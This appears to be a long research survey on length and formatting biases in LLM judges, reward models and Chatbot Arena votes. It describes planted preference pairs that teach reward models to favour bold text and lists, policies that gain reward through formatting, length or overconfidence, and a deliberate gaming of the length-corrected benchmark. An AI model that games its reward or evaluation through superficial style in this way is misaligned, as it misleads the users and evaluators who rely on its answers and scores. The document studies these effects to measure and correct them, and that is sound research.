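P(model's answer wins) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference counts little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, γ, and how strongly that difficulty affects this model, ψ. The benchmark then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rates over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

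Without the instruction term, a hypothetical model with θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8 whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of −0.4 + 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.21, so it wins about 55% of the time. With the length term set to zero, its log-odds are −0.4 and its win rate is about 40%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range on the earlier test from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. With the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while an open model that Snorkel had trained with DPO and ran with best-of-16 sampling fell eight. The Snorkel model's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's.

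The regression could itself be exploited. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where those answers were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost almost every time, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Discouraging large values of φ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%.

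### Checking the correction against voters who favour length

The main evidence that the corrected benchmark is better is its closer agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a suggestive increase (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tended to choose longer answers, and their ranking had no style control in April 2024, so one might have expected that removing the judge's preference for length would reduce the agreement.

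The likeliest explanation is that the judge weighed length more heavily than the voters did. Suppose that a longer answer adds 0.25 to the log-odds of winning with voters and 0.8 with the judge. The raw benchmark then overstates the voters' preference for length by 0.55, while the corrected one, which removes the whole preference, understates it by only 0.25. A correction that removed only the excess would agree better still with the voters. Wu and Aji's experiment fits this explanation, since the gap between long and short answers averaged 93 rating points with crowd workers and 316 with GPT-4. *PARIKSHA* does not, because its human judges chose the longer answer slightly more often than its LLM judges did.

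*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls Arena a "silver standard" that "likely still contains biases". Agreement with Arena is evidence that the corrected benchmark predicts voters' choices, which may partly reflect a preference for length, but it cannot show whether the corrected ranking measures quality better.

### Reward models since 2025

Researchers have not settled how an unbiased reward model should treat length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias, but questions whether people's preferences are independent of length, since thorough answers tend to be longer and users sometimes ask for detail. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid the question by using a narrower standard: when correctness is fixed, extra words alone should not change which answer scores higher.

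Researchers tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). A sound reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest of the five, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance on the unpadded answers and much better on the padded ones, which is the classic bias toward length. Several newer models, close to the best available, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

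The reversal does not hold for every kind of text. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, reward still rose with length. The correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark. The two patterns are compatible, because padding does not improve a completed maths solution, while a longer answer to an open question may well be better. Current reward models still generally favour longer answers, though less strongly than earlier ones, and on mathematics they can favour shorter ones.

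Fein and colleagues also propose a correction in which they subtract the model's average internal activations on concise answers from its average on padded ones, then remove the resulting direction from the activations before the model computes a reward. This reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. It raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 for the Skywork model, as one would expect if that model had been penalising length. Average accuracy across the models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

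### The price of training for brevity

A reward model that passes such tests can still produce a worse policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each of three penalty levels four times.

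| | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once a policy can no longer gain reward from length, training pushes it towards another feature that the reward model overvalues, in this case confidence. Cutting words may also discourage hedging, which reward models tend to score lower. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, and a milder penalty or a better reward model might not have the same effect.

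They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), that method had improved the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11. In the retest on AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the adjustment left the four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before.

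Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far. Telling these apart requires training or selecting a policy and inspecting what it writes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported with enough evidence to rule out these failures, and none included a measure of how confident the resulting policy had become.

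### Longer answers without human votes

Reasoning models' answers can grow longer even though much of their training rewards answers that a program can check, with no human preference involved. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO has a built-in tendency to lengthen outputs, especially wrong ones. A plausible cause is that the algorithm spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and about 0.003 in a 300-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

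In a small test in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems grew modestly, from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later on, while correct answers stayed at 212. Learned rewards can add to this growth. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a strong length bias in reward models that score each step of a solution. A long answer from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained on the votes of people who like long answers.

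## Injecting a taste for bold and lists into a reward model

Bold text is easier to isolate than length because a program can remove the asterisks without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced the effect of formatting from preference data to reward models and then to trained policies. They also planted a preference for bold text and lists in one dataset, so they knew what they had taught the reward model and could look for it in the policy's answers.

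### Formatting in human and GPT-4 choices

Zhang and colleagues first counted patterns in four sets of preference data. One contains human votes from Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval contains GPT-4's verdicts on answers from 258 models. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. RLHFlow-Preference merges several open datasets. Each cell gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected ones.

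| Data | Judge | Average words | With bold | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 49,865 pairs | People | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval, 169,927 pairs | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback, 61,135 pairs | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow-Preference, 700,000 pairs | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

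In the Arena data, answers with bold won at least 63% of the battles in which only one answer had it. That percentage, 7.6 / (7.6 + 4.5), assumes that bold never appeared in both answers. Excluding any battles where it did would subtract the same amount from 7.6 and 4.5, which would raise the percentage. The minimum for lists is 55%. Neither figure controls for which models were competing, so both include any advantage that comes from stronger models formatting more.

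Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favours these patterns more strongly than people do. In the AlpacaEval row, bold is 2.5 times as common among the preferred answers, but this may not reflect a preference for formatting, because one answer in every pair comes from the same baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. If the baseline formats heavily and beats most of its 258 rivals, the gap would be large even with a judge that ignored formatting. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's choices are no more skewed towards these patterns than those of the Arena voters.

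### Pairs that differ in one pattern

Zhang and colleagues had seven small open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept the answers that contained a given pattern. They then removed the pattern from each answer to make 200 pairs per pattern, with the same content in both versions. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models judged the pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

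| Model | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained as a judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model | Compares two answers directly | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that combines several quality scores | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | Ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
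| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | Implicit reward of a DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

With 200 pairs, a model that chose at random would score between 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. Only Zephyr fell below that range for bold. Its training data was a version of UltraFeedback, where bold was nearly as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. OffsetBias shows that retraining a model to correct one set of biases can affect others. The retraining cut the model's preference for bold from 95.5% to 77.5% and raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84.0%.

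The list figures for GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also report wins, ties and losses separately, and those counts give 71% and 82% respectively. The Zephyr correction matters more, because it would mean that Zephyr strongly favours lists and is an exception only for bold.

These percentages record which version scored higher and ignore the margin. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the bold version of any answer. A reward model that learned this perfectly would give the bold version ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 more reward in every pair, so it would always choose the bold version. A score of 95.5% therefore shows that a reward model consistently favors bold, but not that its preference for bold is stronger than people's. GPT-4 Turbo, which could declare a tie, did so in 19% of the bold pairs and 53% of the list pairs. It chose the plain version in only 1% of the bold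 pairs.

A small bonus can still change a verdict when two answers are close in quality. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow that a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. It preferred the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other after Zhang and colleagues put parts of it in bold. Their second example is less clear because the formatted version, as printed, also omits a sentence. Both examples were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often such reversals occur.

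### A few hundred planted pairs

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset with as little formatting signal as possible. They took UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed clearly and deleted every pair in which either answer contained the patterns under study, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the label always favoured the version with bold or with a list. They adapted Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, into a reward model and trained it for one pass over the data, with separate runs for the bold and list pairs.

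| Planted pairs | Share of the data | Reward model chooses bold | Reward model chooses lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With only 100 list pairs among 71,600, the reward model went from no preference to preferring the list 71.5% of the time. The preference for bold took more pairs to appear and then rose abruptly. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs, and it preferred bold 83% of the time and lists 80%. They used more list pairs because the preference for bold dominated when the numbers were equal.

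The unplanted model's 57.5% is barely outside the range that chance would produce with 200 pairs, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a significant bias that survived the filtering.

So few planted pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, and the reward model can predict the label only by rewarding the formatting. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in hundreds of ways, and the model can use any of them to predict the label. The filtering also removed every ordinary pair in which a formatted answer lost, so nothing in the other 99% of the data contradicted the planted pairs.

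Arena votes are much less uniform. Formatted answers often lose, and the answers in a battle also differ in content. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can pick up a weak but perfectly consistent signal, but not that it would acquire the same bias if 0.7% of its training data were ordinary votes for bold answers. The matched test pairs were also made in the same way as the planted ones, which made the learned bias easiest to detect.

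### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to select answers and train models. In best-of-n sampling with the reward model biased towards both patterns, the share of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the reward model had chosen on formatting alone, picking between just two independent answers would have raised the share with bold to 67%. The increase was smaller because the reward model also responds to content, and probably because some prompts lead to bold in every answer and others in none.

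For offline DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst became a training pair. All four reward models, including the one without planted pairs, produced policies that used more bold and more lists than the starting model. The filtered reward model was nearly neutral on matched pairs, so a direct preference for markup can explain little of its policy's increase. It may have scored answers higher for other qualities that tend to come with formatting, such as fuller content in clear steps, and DPO would then have made the formatting more common too.

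Offline training uses one fixed batch of answers from the starting model, while online training keeps generating new answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that hardly used bold and trained it with the reward model biased towards both patterns. The offline run used 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO, an online variant, split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and generated each round's answers with the updated policy. The table also includes two models that other researchers trained online from the same starting point, without planted pairs.

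| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Other researchers' iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Other researchers' PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

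After its first round, the iterative DPO model had about as much formatting as the offline model had after training on three times as many prompts, and the next two rounds added the rest. This is because the reward model can only reinforce bold that appears in the policy's samples. If the starting model uses bold in 0.4% of its answers, and its answers to a prompt vary independently, only about 2% of prompts will have an answer with bold among five samples. Once the policy uses bold in about 4% of its answers, roughly 19% of prompts will have one, so the second round has about ten times as many chances to reinforce it. Offline training misses this increase because it only uses samples from the starting model.

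A policy can also change its formatting much more easily than improve its content. Adding asterisks takes a few tokens and works for almost any question, whereas a correct proof requires an ability the model may not have. The benchmark scores fit this account. Iterative DPO tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length but not formatting. GSM8K accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, and accuracy on a harder mathematics test and a coding test moved by less than one point. With PPO, GSM8K accuracy fell. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore come from formatting, although the trained policies may also have become better at explaining things, which a mathematics test would not detect.

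The experiment has no online run with the filtered reward model, so it can't separate the effect of the planted pairs from the effect of online training itself. The two outside models suggest that the effect of online training is large. One of them, trained on ordinary preference data, used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained on planted pairs. The other, also trained without planted pairs, used bold in 7.9%, so the outcome evidently depends a great deal on the particular reward model and training method. All of these policies have 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat the online experiments with larger ones.

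### Two heads for bold and lists

Zhang and colleagues' remedy adapts ODIN's two-head reward model. One head, Q, is still meant to measure quality, but the other, F, is meant to capture the preference for a pattern, not the preference for length as in ODIN. The first training term still fits the sum of the two heads' outputs to the recorded choices.

In place of length, the second term uses N, the number of bold passages or list items in an answer. Over a batch of answers, training also minimises

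|correlation of Q with N| − correlation of F with N

This is smallest when Q has no correlation with the count and F has a perfect positive correlation with it. The full objective adds the second term twice, once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones, each time multiplied by a weight c that sets how strongly training counteracts the bias.

The correlation is unreliable when a pattern is rare. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of answers contain bold text, so the 128 preferred answers in a batch include only two or three with any. The correlation then depends almost entirely on those few answers and varies widely from batch to batch. If a batch has none, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. Their solution, reordering, groups the pairs by whether they contain the pattern and skips the correlation term for batches without it.

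They tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. RewardBench is a poor measure of formatting bias because few of its pairs have bold or a list in only one answer. They removed those pairs to measure accuracy separately from bias.

| Training | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
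|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads for bold, no reordering (c = 0.1) | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads for bold, reordering (c = 0.1) | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two heads for bold and lists, reordering (c = 0.2) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| All pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

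Deleting every pair that contains the patterns also removes the bias, but it discards 57% of the training data and lowers accuracy by 4 to 8 points in each category. The two heads with reordering are nearly as neutral and lose almost no accuracy, and their accuracy on reasoning rises. Without reordering, the correction for bold lowers chat accuracy more than deletion does. The same correction for lists, which are far more common, barely lowers it at c = 0.1.

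Zhang and colleagues write that they use only the pattern head (F here) for evaluation, which contradicts their equations. The second training term pushes F towards a perfect correlation with the number of bold passages or list items. A reward model that used F alone would choose the formatted version of nearly every matched pair, instead of about half, and would have little basis for telling correct reasoning from incorrect. The reported results make sense only if the evaluation used Q, as ODIN does, so the statement is almost certainly a mistake.

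The baseline row, with no remedy applied, is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say that they trained this model as before but did not filter out formatted answers. If that means they used only ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4's labels produced as strong a bias as the planted pairs did. But *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same two figures, 89.0% and 92.5%, for a dataset with planted bold and list pairs. The exact match suggests that the later paper took its baseline from the earlier one, so it remains unclear whether the training data included planted pairs. The 2025 method brought both win rates close to 50%, as did an earlier format-debiasing method, presumably the two-head one.

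Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank eight existing models, but did not train a policy against it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, Claude 3 Opus and two entries built on GPT-4 Turbo also rose, and all four Llama models fell. A modified 8-billion-parameter Llama still ranked above GPT-4 Turbo. They suspect that a reward model built on Llama favours the way Llama models write, which counting bold and lists would not remove. Fein and colleagues later tested for this kind of preference by measuring how reward changes when an answer is unusually probable under one language model compared with others. This relative probability accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models.

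### Errors dressed up in markdown

A reward model that prefers bold text when two answers are otherwise identical may still choose correctly when one answer is wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a good and a bad answer. The researchers introduced factual errors into the general-knowledge answers and had people confirm them, while automatic checks sorted the mathematics and code answers into right and wrong.

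Every answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed markdown version. Pairing the good answer in each style with the bad answer in each style gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good answer has the richer style in three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in three "normal" ones, and the bad answer has the richer style in three "hard" ones. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that judges content should do well on all three kinds, while one that relies on length or markdown should do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

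The table shows five of the 20 reward models with the highest average accuracy, out of nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

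Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons, including Skywork's, which had the best average. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and reached 56.1%, so size helped only a little. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it leaned towards the plainer answer.

The hard comparisons test length and formatting together, and length probably explains much of the result. In the general-knowledge prompts, the short good answers average 40 tokens and the bad answers in markdown average 489. A reward model that chooses the long answer may be responding to its formatting, but it may also be giving more weight to hundreds of tokens of mostly accurate detail than to a single planted mistake. That choice is still poor when correctness is what matters, but it isn't clean evidence of a preference for markup, which Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs provide.

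RM-Bench also examines how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of the policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues took four policies, each trained by PPO with a reward model that had been trained on a different dataset, and measured how far each policy's score on an automatic chat benchmark dropped when style control was applied. Scores dropped less for policies whose reward models did better on the hard general-knowledge comparisons, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Across mathematics, code and safety tests, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

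### The human baseline for lists

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the correct preference rate on matched pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments instead. For each of five features, including structure, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to increase the feature, then rewrote the results to reduce it again. Because both versions had been rewritten, a general improvement from rewriting could not favour one side. Three people judged each of the structure, length, jargon and flattery pairs, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data then scored the same pairs.

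The reward models chose the more structured version, usually a list, 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They therefore did not exaggerate the human preference for structure, and their choices matched the human majority more closely on this feature than on any other. People chose the padded version in only 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models chose it in 60.1%. The gap for jargon was similar, at 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. A reward model that has correctly learned that 55% of people prefer one version may choose that version every time, but it should not favour the version that most people reject.

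The study also comes closest to a human trial of lists with the content held fixed. The underlying preference for lists could be around 80%, since three judges who each independently chose the list 80% of the time would produce a majority for it in about 90% of pairs. That is far stronger than any effect in the regressions on arena votes. The design may have inflated it, because participants were instructed to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", and the questions were single English sentences, some of which probably called for a list. The paper's appendix gives the wrong instruction for turning a structured answer back into prose, apparently because of a copying error, which makes the pairs harder to reconstruct.

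In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. That is enough to teach a reward model to prefer structure, even though the answers in each pair also differed in content.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by planting pairs, much as Zhang and colleagues had done, but with the opposite label. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original answer as the preferred one. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature had little effect on average RewardBench accuracy. Disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. The 3.4-point fall for length could easily be chance.

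After the treatment, the reward models chose the structured version 10 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though with 100 pairs that rise could also be chance. A 10-point move towards 50% would count as a success by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but it looks like overcorrection when compared with people's choices. Anyone who wants to remove a formatting preference has to decide first whether readers' liking for lists is a fault, and neither experiment measured whether lists helped readers understand more.

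### Remedies since 2025

The RM-Bench accuracies date from 2024, and newer reward models are less sensitive to length, so those figures should not be used to describe the reward models of 2026. But researchers still treat formatting as an open problem. *RightDiff* (2026) uses RM-Bench to check a new kind of reward model for stylistic bias, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the benchmark's hard comparisons. Their use of RM-Bench is only indirect evidence that the bias persists, because papers that propose remedies tend to choose tests on which existing models do badly.

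Some newer methods correct a finished reward model without changing its training data. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features in the reward model, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responds consistently to the double asterisks of markdown bold, in texts as different as property advertisements and staff interviews. The formatting features occur early in the network and transfer well between reward models, so a developer can use one fixed set to correct several models. The benefit depends on how heavily each model originally relied on formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects the model while it scores answers, addressing biases that include length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold.

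*BiasReducer* also adds a test made from real votes. From Arena's 140,000 released battles, it keeps those in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that follows style will get these wrong. The test is closer to how arena voters behave than planted errors are, but even an ideal reward model would miss some of the pairs, because choosing battles by their surprising outcome also picks up careless votes, in which the longer answer really was better.

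These scoring tests don't show how a policy would behave after training on the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made their policy more overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo's matched-pair choices were almost as one-sided on exclamation marks and eager opening phrases as on bold, and a reward model that is neutral on bold might push a policy towards one of those or another superficial feature. To test this, one could repeat Zhang and colleagues' three rounds of iterative DPO with the two-head reward model and count every pattern in the answers, including those the correction left out.

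## Training and selecting models on arena votes

The planted pairs showed that a reward model can learn a preference for bold text from a faint but perfectly consistent signal. Real arena votes are much noisier. Developers can use them by training on data from the battles, or by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one that voters like most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined both practices in April 2025, using records of about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of its thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in Arena, as the paper discloses.

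### Who receives the data

Every battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives. When an outside host runs the model, its developer often has to rely on published data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from the model's battles. From shares of battles, the researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Entering more variants brings in more data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

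Most of this advantage comes from knowing what visitors ask rather than which answers they prefer. A company's server log contains the prompts and its own model's answers, but not the rival answer or the vote. The prompts are still useful because many of them recur. Cohere received 197,217 single-question conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, and removing duplicates cut the monthly totals by 20% on average. About 7% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January.

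### Fine-tuning on arena samples

To estimate the value of arena data, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command models three times, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The runs differed only in the share of examples that came from arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding examples.

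GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena had picked from its visitors' questions. The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

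The win rate rose 112% in relative terms. If human voters made the same choices as GPT-4o, this gain would be worth about 200 Arena points. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, but not steadily as the share of arena data increased. The paper interprets the contrast as evidence of possible overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to arena questions without becoming more capable in general.

The paper did not measure the length or formatting of any model's answers, so it cannot show that arena data made them longer or more heavily formatted. The experiment also did not train on votes. It used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers without comparing them with rejected ones. The paper describes the examples only as samples from Arena battles, and does not state which models wrote the answers or whether the answers had won. If leading chatbots wrote them, the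 model would have picked up those chatbots' formatting even if no voter cared about it.

The gain on ArenaHard has at least three possible sources. A model trained on many arena questions has probably seen something close to the test questions. It may also have become better at tasks such as explaining a concept or writing a program, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. Finally, the gain could come from style alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate moved by about 41 points when only the requested amount of detail changed, a larger shift than in the fine-tuning experiment. AlpacaEval used a different judge and different questions, so this result shows only that an effect of this size is possible.

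Another fine-tuning run, with the same arena prompts but with answers written in the style of Cohere's other examples, would have helped to separate these explanations. Any gain that remained could not have come from the style of the arena answers.

### LLM judges and SOS-Bench

ArenaHard relies on an LLM judge, and such judges can reward a model for changes that do not affect its scores on tests with known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOS-Bench to check this. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in total. Every question has a known answer, so no judge has to choose between two texts. The score in each of the three areas is an average of accuracies, adjusted for the size of each test.

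They compared these scores with ArenaHard results for three versions of Llama 3 8B, named after their fine-tuning datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

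The judge preferred all three models after DPO, although all three had lost some knowledge. The changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error, about 3.5 points. Safety is a partial exception to the paper's main finding that judges' preferences do not correlate with any of the three areas, because the model that gained the most in the judge's preference also gained five points in safety.

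The Magpie model's results resemble those of Cohere's. Its win rate on ArenaHard rose by 23 points while its knowledge score fell by about two. But GPT-4, not Arena visitors, scored the answers used to train it, so a large gain on ArenaHard doesn't require arena votes.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four LLM judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style the most weight. The correlations are equally consistent with a judge forming one impression of an answer and repeating it in the style verdict, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers seem to have done with accuracy.

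Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. The researchers took the Magpie model's answers after DPO and used GPT-4o-mini to judge altered versions. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Shortening the answers, which GPT-4o-mini did with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, lowered it by 63%, and an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge penalised brevity and rudeness much more than a false statement.

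No human voters took part, so these results describe only LLM judges. The paper's only evidence about people is a comparison of eight leading models. Chatbot Arena scores correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers, while ArenaHard scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51. Human votes may therefore follow measured ability more closely than the LLM judge's choices do, but eight models are too few to establish this. Feuer and colleagues also caution against generalising to all LLM-judge benchmarks, since they tested only one.

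### Markdown and refusals in Arena's votes

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that arena votes can affect a trained model. The researchers looked for voters' preferences without deciding in advance which features to count. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, and converted each remaining answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network describes each pair with a few features from a limited set, here about four out of 32. A language model described each feature from examples, and a logistic regression estimated how the feature related to the vote, controlling for word count.

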